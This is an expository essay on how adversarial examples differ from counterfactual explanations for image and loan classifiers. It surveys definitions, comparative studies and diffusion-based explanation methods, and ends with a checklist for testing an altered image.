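Browne and Swift argue that adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations differ in what the changed values mean to people. A list of pixel values is mathematically no different from a list containing an income and a grade average. But an applicant understands what an income is, while knowing how red one pixel was doesn't help anyone understand why a model answered "building". An explanation doesn't have to justify the decision. If changing a job applicant's race would change a hiring decision, this explains the decision and gives people a reason to reject it.

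Browne and Swift think people could explain image models in the same way if they knew what the units inside a network stood for. People could then say, for example, that the model would have answered "car" instead of "building" if its hubcap detector had responded more strongly. Few units stand for just one kind of thing, though, and Browne and Swift mention one that responded to cats, foxes and cars. *Generative Example-Based Explanations* (2024) also makes human understandability the crucial difference between adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations.

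Freiesleben objects that an understandable change can still be an attack. For example, an applicant might get a loan by claiming to have two more pets than she has. Everybody understands the number of pets, and the bank probably won't check it. This is a good objection to using meaning to tell adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations, but an explanation still needs to mean something to the person who receives it.

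### Different aims

Verma, Dickerson and Hines (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning*, consider the searches for adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations similar but their aims different. An attacker usually wants a change to an image that nobody notices, and often wants the model to be confident in its wrong answer. The paper's example of someone who wants an explanation is Alice, who was denied a mortgage. If $10,000 more income would be enough, she doesn't want to hear that $50,000 more would also work. She would rather change one thing than several, and advice to become ten years younger is useless to her.

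Researchers build these wishes into the search, as Verma and colleagues describe. They allow only changes that Alice could make, and they add two penalties to the distance, one for changing many features and one for producing an input unlike the training data.

Freiesleben replies that these aims can coincide. An attacker may want a realistic input because it looks less suspicious, and an applicant may ask for an explanation to cheat. If only the aim distinguished adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations, the same altered application would be an explanation for one person and an attack for another. This may describe how people use such applications, but it doesn't help a tester who doesn't know why somebody altered an input.

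### Whether the model has to be wrong

For Freiesleben, the difference is that an adversarial example must make the model give a wrong answer, whereas a counterfactual explanation works whether the model's new answer is right or wrong.

The argument uses an imaginary perfect classifier, which gives the correct answer for every input that has one. A search that starts from an image of a 3 can return a similar image that this classifier labels a 9. Because the classifier is perfect, the new image really is a 9. The classifier therefore has counterfactuals but no adversarial examples, so the two can't be the same.

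The conclusion follows only if an adversarial example must be an error. Criterion A doesn't require an error, so it counts some of a perfect classifier's correct answers as successful attacks, which is a good reason to side with Freiesleben.

As a 3 gradually turns into a 9, it passes through images on which people disagree. These have no correct label, so a perfect classifier can label them either way. A counterfactual search looks for the closest image that the classifier labels differently, so it will probably stop at one of these instead of a clear 9. It could even find an image in which people see no digit. Such images would explain little, even though the classifier had made no error, so the search also needs to require a result that people recognise.

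Formally, Freiesleben calls x' adversarial for x if

$$d(x,x') < \varepsilon, \qquad f(x') \neq f(x), \qquad f(x') \neq O(x')$$

where O(x') stands for the true label, often one supplied by human experts. This combines criteria A and B, and it doesn't require the human label to stay the same. A 3 that has become a 5 therefore counts as an adversarial example if the model now answers 8. If the model still answers 3, the image doesn't count, even though the answer is now wrong, so the definition leaves out invariance-based examples. A perturbation that corrects an earlier mistake doesn't count, which avoids one of the oddities of criterion A.

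A lesser difference is that a counterfactual must be the closest input with a different answer, while an adversarial example can be anywhere within ε. Suppose a woman would get a loan if she earned €5,000 more. An application with that salary and the gender changed to male would also succeed, but if the bank showed her that version, she would wrongly conclude that her gender had counted against her. Attackers don't need the closest input, and examples further past the decision boundary often fool other models more reliably. Freiesleben gives closeness less weight than misclassification because a nearly closest input may still explain something, whereas a correctly classified input is no use as an attack.

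*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) summarises this position as saying that adversarial examples are the counterfactuals that the model gets wrong. But under the formal definitions, neither group contains the other. An adversarial example need not be the closest input, as a counterfactual must be, and a counterfactual may be correctly classified or lie beyond ε.

Altmeyer and colleagues distinguish the two by size. During training, they search for a counterfactual in small steps and save the last intermediate result in which no feature has changed by more than ε. They treat this as an adversarial example and train the model to give it the original label. They compare the finished counterfactual, which may have changed much more, with real examples of the new class. This rule is easy to apply, but like the standard test, it relies on the assumption that small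 changes don't alter the right answer.

### Loan decisions without an independent right answer

Freiesleben's definition needs a true label, and some decisions may not have one. Browne and Swift contrast predictions that describe the world with decisions that shape it. A handwritten 6 is a 6 whatever label a model gives it. But if a bank lets a model decide who gets a loan, Browne and Swift see no truth independent of the model's decision. Taken literally, this would mean that none of the model's decisions could be wrong, so nobody could attack it, including the applicant with imaginary pets.

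The bank can avoid this conclusion by stating what counts as a correct decision. If it wants to lend to people who will repay, it has made a mistake when a borrower defaults. It can check repayment for the loans it makes, but not for people it rejects or for an altered application that no real person has submitted. Altmeyer and colleagues want a loan counterfactual to resemble the records of people who did repay, which gives some indirect evidence that such an applicant would repay.

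If the bank instead wants to follow its own written policy, a loan officer who knows the facts can say what the correct decision is. The bank has no errors to find only if it accepts whatever the model outputs. In that case, it would have to define an attack by something other than a model error, such as a false statement on the form.

The correct decision depends on the applicant as well as the form. Suppose two people submit identical applications, each stating the higher salary from the bank's explanation. One has had a pay rise and the other is lying. Approval may be right for the honest applicant and wrong for the liar, although the model receives the same x' from both. Nobody can tell from x' alone whether an applicant is following the explanation or committing fraud. This problem rarely arises when people label a photograph, because they judge the image itself.

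Freiesleben suggests a definition that wouldn't need a true label. A change would be adversarial if it were small and altered only features that don't causally affect the outcome but do affect the model's answer. In a loan application, the number of pets would probably be such a feature, but salary wouldn't. An expert might be able to list these features for a loan, but could hardly do so for the pixels of a photograph. The definition would also leave out an applicant who lies about their salary, since salary does affect whether people can repay.

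Even an honest applicant can follow a correct explanation and still be rejected. In another of Freiesleben's examples, someone works for years to earn the extra €5,000, and the model then rejects her because of her age.

### When both kinds of method find the same change

In *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) worked out when counterfactual explanation methods and adversarial attacks give the same result on tabular data. They studied models whose score is linear, at least near the input, so that f(x) = wᵀx + b. An input is approved when its score is above 0.

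They compared the search by Wachter and colleagues with two attacks. DeepFool steps towards the nearest point where a linear version of the model would change its answer, and C&W balances the size of the change against the chance of success. With L2 distances, the methods change the input by

$$\delta_{\text{counterfactual}} = \frac{s-f(x)}{\|w\|^2+\lambda}\,w, \qquad \delta_{\text{DeepFool}} = \frac{-f(x)}{\|w\|^2}\,w, \qquad \delta_{\text{C\&W}} = c\,w$$

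where s is the score that the counterfactual search aims for and c is the weight that C&W puts on success. In this version, λ multiplies the distance instead of the answer, so a smaller λ puts more emphasis on the answer.

All these changes lie along the same line and can differ only in how far they go. If s is 0, the counterfactual approaches the DeepFool result as λ shrinks to 0. The counterfactual matches the C&W result if c equals the fraction in front of w.

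Suppose an applicant's score is −2 and w has length 1. DeepFool moves the application by 2, while the counterfactual search moves it by 1.82 if λ is 0.1 and by 1.98 if λ is 0.01. If the score is −0.2 and λ is 0.1, the two distances differ by only 0.02, so the methods give the closest results for applicants who were nearly approved.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also prove upper bounds on the gap for other settings. On real data, no measured gap exceeded its bound, although the bounds were fairly loose on two of the three datasets.

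They then compared two methods that search the code of a generative model, C-CHVAE for explanations and NAE, short for natural adversarial example, for attacks. If both methods use the same generator and may change every feature, they solve the same problem. Their results can still differ, but they are never further apart than

$$L\,(r_{\text{explanation}} + r_{\text{attack}})$$

where each r is how far the search moved in the code, and L is the most that the output can change per unit of movement. With L = 2 and movements of 0.3 and 0.4, the results are at most 1.4 apart. This is a weak guarantee, because two changes in opposite directions could also satisfy it.

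The experiments used Adult (census records of 48,842 people, for predicting who earns over $50,000), COMPAS (10,000 criminal defendants, for predicting bail decisions) and German Credit (1,000 credit applications). For each person, Pawelczyk and colleagues ranked the features twice, by how the attack changed them and by how the explanation changed them. The table shows the average correlation between the two rankings for small neural networks, where 1 is perfect agreement.

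| Attack | Wachter's search, COMPAS | Wachter's search, Adult | C-CHVAE, COMPAS | C-CHVAE, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C&W | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| DeepFool | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| NAE | 0.71 | 0.74 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

A method's search procedure mattered more than whether its inventors designed it for attack or explanation. The near-perfect agreement between C-CHVAE and NAE is unsurprising, though, because the researchers gave both methods the same generative model.

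The study also left out much of what is supposed to make counterfactuals useful to people. It used L2 distance instead of the distance that Wachter and colleagues recommend for keeping changes few, and it let the search alter every feature, including age. The results therefore don't show that the advice a bank would give looks like an attack. The study didn't check whether the new answers were correct either, so it shows that the methods behave alike but not that the explanations are errors.

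### Noise that truthfully describes the model

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to think that the noise added to an image of a 3 can describe the model accurately, even when the altered image still looks like the same 3 and so seems to explain nothing.

They call a feature useful if it correlates with the true label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted perturbation. For two classes, with y = +1 or −1 and φ(x) as the value of the feature, the conditions are

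$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,\varphi(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y\,\varphi(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0$$

The shape of an animal's ears might help a classifier identify the animal and also be hard for an attacker to change. A faint texture that tends to occur in photographs of cats might also help the classifier, but an attacker could easily add or remove it.

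To test whether models use such features, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered training photographs so that an ordinary network assigned each one a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the photographs with those classes. To a person, the new training set looked mislabelled, with dogs labelled "cat" and ships labelled "frog". Yet a new network trained only on these photographs did well on ordinary test photographs. The changes that made the first network classify a photograph as a cat must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of cats.

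In a stricter version of the experiment, every class received the label of the next class on the list, so all cats were labeled "deer". A network that relied on the visible animals would classify real cats as deer. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions and found that even the network trained on the stricter one learned something useful about real photographs.

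So it can be true that the model would have classified the photograph as a cat if it had contained this noise, and the noise can reflect a pattern that the model regularly relies on. Ilyas and colleagues add that methods which force explanations to look meaningful hide such patterns. They argue that explanations can't be both faithful to a model and meaningful to people unless developers pay attention to how they train the model.

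An obvious objection is that a person can't use the noise. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes non-robust features as noise-like and meaningless to humans. Someone comparing two apparently identical 3s can't tell what the model responded to or predict its answer to the next image. The noise has therefore explained nothing to that person, although this doesn't refute Ilyas and colleagues, because a statement can be true even if people can't understand it.

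*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that some patterns in adversarial noise that look meaningless by themselves are linked to patterns people recognise. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) raises the question of whether people would use such patterns in their own categories if they could see them.

Some noise doesn't reflect a useful feature, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Crawford and colleagues call these cases "adversarial bugs", meaning quirks of one trained network. They made altered images that fooled one network but not others trained from different random starting points. When they applied the slight flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in training, the network gave about 86% of these images their original label again. Images from an ordinary attack kept the attacker's chosen label 95% of the time.

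A tester can check a noisy explanation by running the altered image through several separately trained copies of the network. If their classifications change too, the noise probably contains a pattern from the data. If they don't, the explanation is still true of the original network, but it reveals a quirk of that network rather than a general way of recognising cats.

Crawford and colleagues found that on ordinary networks, quirks, or bugs, made up a sizable share of successful attacks at small perturbation limits, while attacks at larger limits mostly used patterns from the data. Freiesleben requires a counterfactual to be the closest input with a new answer, so counterfactuals may be especially likely to depend on such quirks.

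### Which changes can attack, explain or do both

An attack must make the model give a wrong answer, while a counterfactual explanation must change the model's answer by changing the input in a way people can understand. The cases below start from an image that people read as a 3.

| People now see | Model's answer, before and after | Can it be an attack? | Can it be a counterfactual explanation? |
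|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3, then 8 | Yes | Yes, if people can see and understand the change |
| 5 | 3, then 5 | No, the new answer is right | Yes, it shows how the model tells a 3 from a 5 |
| 5 | 3, then 8 | Yes, unless the attacker needs people to see a 3 | Yes, it shows what the model mistakes for an 8 |
| 5 | 3, then 3 | Yes under criterion B, no under Freiesleben's definition | No, the answer hasn't changed |
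| 3 | 8, then 3 | No, the new answer is right | Yes, it shows what caused the earlier mistake |
| No digit | 3, then 8 | Yes under criterion B, no under Freiesleben's definition | Rarely, because people can't interpret the result |

An altered image that keeps its human label can therefore serve as both an attack and an explanation. If a thick grey line across an image of a 3 makes the model answer 8, the model is wrong, and anyone can see what misled it. Faint noise with the same effect is just as good an attack but a much worse explanation, because people can't easily see it.

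If changing an input changes the label a human would assign, and the model correctly follows, the new input is a counterfactual explanation but not an adversarial example. But people who want to contest a decision or find a fault may learn more from a case the model gets wrong. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. Some of the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race, while those for white students did not. This is good evidence that race affected the predictions for those Black students. Race may also have affected the predictions for white students, because a counterfactual shows only some of the changes that would alter a prediction.

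## Producing explanations that change what a person sees

Suppose a developer wants to know why a network labels a photograph "cheetah" and not "tiger". Running an attack towards "tiger" changes the label, but on an ordinary network the new photograph looks the same as the old one. The added noise may reflect patterns the network uses, as Ilyas and colleagues argued, but the developer can't see them.

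Demanding a smaller change doesn't help. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) trained a generator to draw explanations for a classifier and tried penalising every difference from the original image. The generator learned to return the original with invisible noise added, which changed the classifier's answer and kept the penalty low.

A useful explanation has to differ from the original in a way a person can see and describe. Researchers have tried to ensure this by attacking a robust classifier instead of an ordinary one, filtering the change through an image generator, and allowing only edits to chosen regions or concepts.

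### Attacking a robust classifier

An adversarially trained classifier resists faint noise, so an attack on it has to make larger changes. These changes often look like features of the new class, and Gaziv and colleagues found that they can change the label people give the image.

Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, designed an attack that gathers the change into a few patches, which should make it easier to interpret. It looks for the perturbation δ that minimises

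$$L(f(x+\delta),\,y') + \lambda_s \sum_g \left(1 - e^{-\|\delta_g\|^2/2\sigma^2}\right) + \lambda_\infty\, r(\delta)$$

The first term pushes the model towards the new class y'. The second roughly counts the small overlapping windows g that contain any change, and the third discourages large changes to single values. The attack starts with a large σ and reduces it. A window whose change has an L2 size of 0.1 adds only 0.005 to the count when σ is 1, but almost exactly 1 when σ is 0.01. Once σ is small, spreading the change over many windows raises the count sharply, so the attack concentrates it in fewer.

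On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the attack always fooled an ordinary ResNet-152. When it aimed for the least likely class, it changed 1,957 pixels on average, compared with 2,953 for the best competing attack. Heshmati and colleagues acknowledge that these changes meant little to people. On two robust networks, the changes looked more like parts of the new class. When the attack pushed the same photograph towards "snail", the result also differed for each network, which suggests that the pictures reflect what each network has learned.

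Heshmati and colleagues' evidence that people can interpret these changes is a figure with two photographs. They also report an "interpretability score", but it measures how much of the change falls on pixels the network is sensitive to, so meaningless noise on those pixels could get a perfect score.

The bigger drawback is that robust networks are less accurate, so few developers use them. *Diffusion-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Väth, Frühwald and colleagues, 2023) lists a robust ImageNet network with 57.9% accuracy and an ordinary one with 87.8%. A developer who uses the ordinary network learns little about it by attacking the robust one.

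### Filtering out the noise with a diffusion model

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in many small steps. Given a photograph with a moderate amount of noise added, it keeps the layout and redraws the details. An explanation method can steer the redrawing towards a new class, and the result should still look like a photograph because the model has learned what photographs look like.

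Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations*, do this as follows:

1. Add noise to the photograph, stopping halfway through a process of 200 steps.
2. Estimate what the noisy image would look like without the noise, and compute which change to it would make the classifier more confident in the new class.
3. Move the image in that direction, and also back towards the original photograph. Both movements have a fixed relative strength, so the same settings work for different images and classifiers.
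4. Remove a little noise and repeat.

With an ordinary classifier, this still changes almost nothing that people can see, because the directions it supplies are themselves mostly noise. Augustin and colleagues therefore bring in a robust classifier as a helper. Let v be the direction that the explained classifier supplies and w the one from the helper, both of length 1. If the angle between them exceeds a limit α, the method moves along

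$$u = \cos(\alpha)\,v + \sin(\alpha)\,w_\perp$$

where w⊥ is the part of w at right angles to v, rescaled to length 1. With α at 30°, this is 0.87v + 0.5w⊥. A small enough step along u always makes the explained classifier more confident in the new class, as long as α is below 90°, while w⊥ adds changes that people can recognise.

Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie developed two other diffusion methods that don't need a robust helper. DiME (2022) estimates a clean image at every step and uses it to steer the redrawing. This takes about 1,800 steps per picture, according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues, 2026). ACE (2023) runs an attack through the diffusion model, which filters out much of the noise, and then restores the original pixels wherever the change isn't needed.

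A classifier can have quirks even among natural-looking images, so a realistic result can still be an adversarial example. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, address this with a method called the smooth counterfactual explorer (SCE):

1. Train a copy of the classifier to give the same answers, but on attacked and blended images as well as ordinary ones. This smooths out many of the quirks.
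2. Use the copy to choose each change, and pass the change through a diffusion model.
3. After every step, reset parts of the picture to their original pixels, so that only a few features differ.
4. Stop when the original classifier, not the copy, changes its answer.
5. Search again, but block the changes already found, so that the next picture shows a different reason.

On photographs of faces, SCE changed a classifier's answer about smiling in 81% of attempts, compared with at least 99% for competing methods. But its successive explanations of one photograph differed from each other much more than theirs did. In one example, SCE changed the answer either by putting heavy make-up over the smile or by drawing a black outline around the face without altering the smile.

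Bender, Herrmann and colleagues tested which parts of the method matter by removing them one at a time, using artificial pictures of a square on a plain background. Without the smoothed copy, the method changed the classifier's answer in only 2% of attempts. Without the diffusion model, it succeeded in 48.5%, but most of those successful changes did not work on a retrained copy of the classifier.

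### Editing regions and concepts

An older approach needs no generator. It pastes regions from a photograph of the new class into the original photograph until the classifier's prediction changes. *Looking in the Mirror* notes that the results are often hard to interpret, and *Towards Fine-Grained Interpretability* (2025) notes that trying every possible replacement is slow.

Oueslati and colleagues edit concepts instead. They add a layer to a diffusion model to represent named attributes, such as "smiling" or "young". The user switches one attribute on or off, and the model redraws the face to match. At each step, the method also computes which parts of the picture most affect the prediction and keeps the rest close to the original.

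This changed a separate classifier's answer about smiling for 97.9% of faces, compared with 99.8% for a version of the method by Augustin and colleagues. The edits were smaller (an average change per value of 0.0156, compared with 0.0227) and left fewer faces too damaged for face-detection software to find. However, the user chooses which concept to test. If drawing a smile makes the classifier answer "smiling", that confirms that it responds to smiles but doesn't rule out that it also responds to other features.

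Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*, search for the concepts that matter to a given classifier. They start from a public dictionary of 6,144 directions in the internal representation of CLIP, a widely used image model. To test direction k, they change the photograph's representation z to

$$z' = z + (c'_k - c_k)\,v_k$$

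where v_k is the direction, c_k is the photograph's current value along it, and c'_k is the highest or lowest value found in a set of real photographs. A diffusion model then turns z' back into a picture. The edit counts as verified only if the real classifier changes its answer to the picture and CLIP confirms that the intended value moved the right way.

They applied this to a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars, and found three directions that a developer would have misjudged from their names alone. One of the highest-ranked directions, "tracks", had 40 verified changes of answer. From the before-and-after pictures, they concluded that the cue was a central view down a receding track, not rails in general. The other two, which automatic labelling had named "bin" and "travelling", altered the body of the car, which is legitimate evidence.

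The method is also fast. On the artificial squares, it made about 48 pictures per second, while SCE took around 50 seconds per picture. But repairing the classifier with SCE's pictures removed more of its errors, 90.6% compared with 77.0%.

### A classifier that relies on a copyright tag

Bender, Herrmann and colleagues also added a mark like a copyright tag to the bottom right corner of face photographs, so that it tended to appear with a smile. A classifier trained on these photographs partly relied on the tag.

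Suppose a photograph of a smiling woman has a tag in the corner, and a model switches its label from "smiling" to "not smiling" when somebody removes the tag. The model is wrong, because people still see the same smile. The edited photograph is therefore an adversarial example, even under criterion C. Like the 3 with a thick grey line across it, it is also a good explanation, because anyone can see what misled the model.

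If an explanation method closes the woman's mouth instead, and both the model and people then say she isn't smiling, the counterfactual is valid. But it makes the model look sensible and doesn't reveal the tag, so a developer looking for faults learns more from the picture whose human label stayed the same.

Such cues occur in real data too. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe one classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag and another that detected pneumonia from marks hospitals had left on X-rays. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal these faults if the test images contain the same cues.

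Väth and colleagues require a counterfactual explanation to be a realistic example of the new class, and otherwise treat it as adversarial. This rule is sensible for someone who wants to see what a tiger looks like to a classifier, but as a general requirement it would reject the photograph without the tag, which reveals the tag's effect on the classifier.

The human label is still useful for deciding what to do with each picture. In both studies, Bender and colleagues use a repair method in which a "teacher" checks whether an edit changed the feature that defines the class. If it did, the new answer is right and the picture is discarded. If the edit changed only a misleading cue, the picture joins the training data with its original label. For the freight cars, the first author acted as the teacher, and one round of repair on the "tracks" cue raised accuracy from 96.4% to 97.2%, removing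 about a fifth of the errors. In their comparison of five repair methods, Delzer and Bender found this one the most consistently effective. Since Bender also developed it, a comparison by an outside group would be more convincing.

### Blocking the misleading cue

Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering*, take the opposite approach and try to keep misleading cues out of explanations. They first train a network to split the classifier's internal features into those that determine the label and "spurious" ones that merely accompany it, on the assumption that the two are independent. They then attack the image in small steps:

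$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t - \eta\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla L(f(x_t),\,y') + \nabla L_S\right)\right)$$

The first gradient moves the image towards the new class y', and the second, from a penalty L_S, keeps the spurious features from changing. Π keeps the image within a limit, and η is the step size. A diffusion model filters out noise during the search. Finally, the method finds the regions that need to change and repaints the picture so that the rest matches the original.

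On one set of face photographs, the method changed the answer about smiling in 97.9% of cases and the answer about age in 96.2%, compared with 77.5% and 63.5% for ACE. GPT-4o rated the pictures for qualities such as realism and preferred the method's pictures to those from competing methods on seven of eight datasets.

When Qiao and colleagues strengthened the penalty, fewer answers changed, which they attribute to many of the earlier successes having relied on spurious shortcuts. If so, the classifier does use those shortcuts, and a stronger penalty produces explanations that hide them. In one of their examples, ACE drew dark patches on some young women's chins to make the women look old to a classifier, apparently because beards go with age in photographs of men. If the classifier does treat a dark chin as a sign of age, the patch is the most informative part of the picture, though Qiao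 and colleagues count it as an unwanted artefact.

They block such changes because people can't act on them. That is reasonable for someone who wants a legitimate way to get a different result, but it doesn't help a developer or auditor who wants to know what is wrong with the model.

A generator can hide a cue without any penalty because its training data contained few images of the kind needed to show it. When Oueslati and colleagues used their model to add beards to women, a separate classifier detected a beard in only 1.3% of the results, compared with 74.8% for the rival method. They describe this as respecting the correlations in the data. But Bender, Herrmann and colleagues found a classifier whose prediction could change from "blond" to "not blond" when a beard appeared. A generator that doesn't add beards to women can't reveal that fault in a photograph of a woman.

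### Realistic changes that the model ignores

The opposite fault is showing too much. A method might turn a cheetah into a convincing tiger, with stripes and a heavier head. The classifier may have responded only to a slight change in colour, while the generator added the stripes because tigers have them. A developer who sees the image may then wrongly conclude that the classifier relies on stripes.

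A robust helper makes this more likely. *Latent Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) measured the angle between the explained classifier's direction and the helper's as the method by Augustin and colleagues altered 100 images. The angle exceeded 60° in 97.73% of cases, so the method almost always brought in the helper's direction. The paper concludes that the explained classifier had little effect on how the pictures looked, and that the changes can't be credited to it alone.

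This conclusion is compatible with the guarantee that each small step makes the explained classifier more confident. That classifier's contribution to the step can change its answer while looking like noise, and nearly everything people notice can come from the helper, in which case the picture shows the helper's representation of a tiger.

Chowdhury and colleagues try to avoid the problem by using the explained classifier itself to determine the change. They take its internal features for the image and move them straight across the boundary between the old and new classes. A generator draws a picture for each point along the way, so people can watch a 4 gradually become a 9. This removes the outside classifier, but the generator may add details that the explained classifier does not use.

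### Tests for faithfulness and usefulness

A simple control is to run the method on a classifier that has learned nothing, and Väth and colleagues included a network with random weights among the seven they studied. If the method draws stripes for that network too, the stripes must come from the helper or the diffusion model. They used other classifiers instead of people to check whether each picture resembles the new class. This makes it practical to check thousands of pictures, but classifiers trained on the same data may share the same misleading cues.

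Testing an altered image on separately trained copies of a network is useful here too, because it can expose the quirks of a single network. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues ran altered versions of the photographs with the copyright tag through a second classifier, trained to imitate the first from different random starting weights. Because they had planted the tag themselves, they could also measure whether the explanations helped repair the fault. They simulated a user who knew the truth, retrained the classifier with this user's corrections, and calculated the share of its errors that disappeared on photographs in which the tag was no longer correlated with smiling.

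| Method | Answer changed | Of these, also changed for the second classifier | Errors removed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiME | 88.5% | 12.4% | 3.0% |
| FastDiME, a quicker version | 57.5% | 14.8% | 8.3% |
| ACE | 34.0% | 55.9% | 37.8% |
| SCE | 94.0% | 100.0% | 69.6% |

DiME changed the first classifier's answer almost as often as SCE did, but only about 11% of its attempts also worked on the second. The ranking by errors removed is quite different from the ranking by answers changed, so a high rate of changed answers is poor evidence that explanations are useful. When a transformer replaced the first classifier, SCE still came first but removed only 30.9% of the errors.

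Passing the second-classifier test isn't enough either. In the 2026 study by Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 95.4% of an older method's changed answers on a hair-colour task passed the test, but retraining on its pictures removed only about 5% of the errors. The method tends to change several features at once, such as hair colour and gender, so its pictures often don't show which one mattered.

To separate the features, a tester can undo the edits one at a time. Suppose an explanation of the classifier that relies on the tag closes the woman's mouth, removes the tag and dims the light. The results might look like this:

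| Edits made | Model's confidence in "smiling" | Do people see a smile? |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | Yes |
| All three | 15% | No |
| All except removing the tag | 85% | No |
| All except closing the mouth | 20% | Yes |
| All except dimming the light | 15% | No |
| Only removing the tag | 20% | Yes |

Closing the mouth changed the human label, but removing the tag changed the model's answer. The model seems sensible in the picture with all three edits because the smile disappears and the answer changes to match. The tester should also make each edit by itself, as in the last row. If either of two edits is enough to change the answer, undoing just one will leave the new answer in place, and both will look irrelevant.

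The most direct test of an explanation's usefulness is whether it helps people predict the model's answers. One group sees explanations and another sees only the model's answers, and both then guess its answers to new photographs. If the second group is right 60% of the time, the study would need about 150 independent guesses from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement to 75% in the first. A third group could see similar training photographs instead of explanations. This comparison is demanding. Bender, Kunz and colleagues cite user studies in which heatmaps of important pixels helped people judge a model's decisions no better than such photographs did.

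None of the results above for the diffusion, concept and sparse methods comes from a prediction test of this kind. The simulated-user test is easier to repeat and measures something practical, but it starts with the misleading cue already identified, whereas a real developer would have to notice the tag.

### A checklist for an altered image

1. Did the model's answer change? Run the saved picture through the model itself, not a smoothed copy or a helper, and check that the answer is the class the method was aiming for. For one network that Väth and colleagues tested, only 45% of the pictures got the intended class, although none kept the old one. Then try the picture on a second, separately trained copy.

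2. Did the human label change? Ask people what the picture shows, without telling them the model's answer or showing them the original. Afterwards, show them both versions and ask them to describe the difference. If they can't, the picture explains nothing to them.

3. Which edit caused each change? Undo each edit in turn, make each one alone, and put every version to both the model and people. The table shows how to interpret an edit that people can see.

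| Does the edit change the model's answer? | Does it change the human label? | What the edit shows |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model responds to something that people also use to name the class. |
| Yes | No | The model relies on a misleading cue or is too sensitive to a harmless change. Keep the picture, with its original label, for repairing the model. |
| No | Yes | The model may be ignoring something that matters. The edit doesn't explain its new answer. |
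| No | No | The generator probably added a detail that doesn't matter. Remove it before showing anyone the explanation. |
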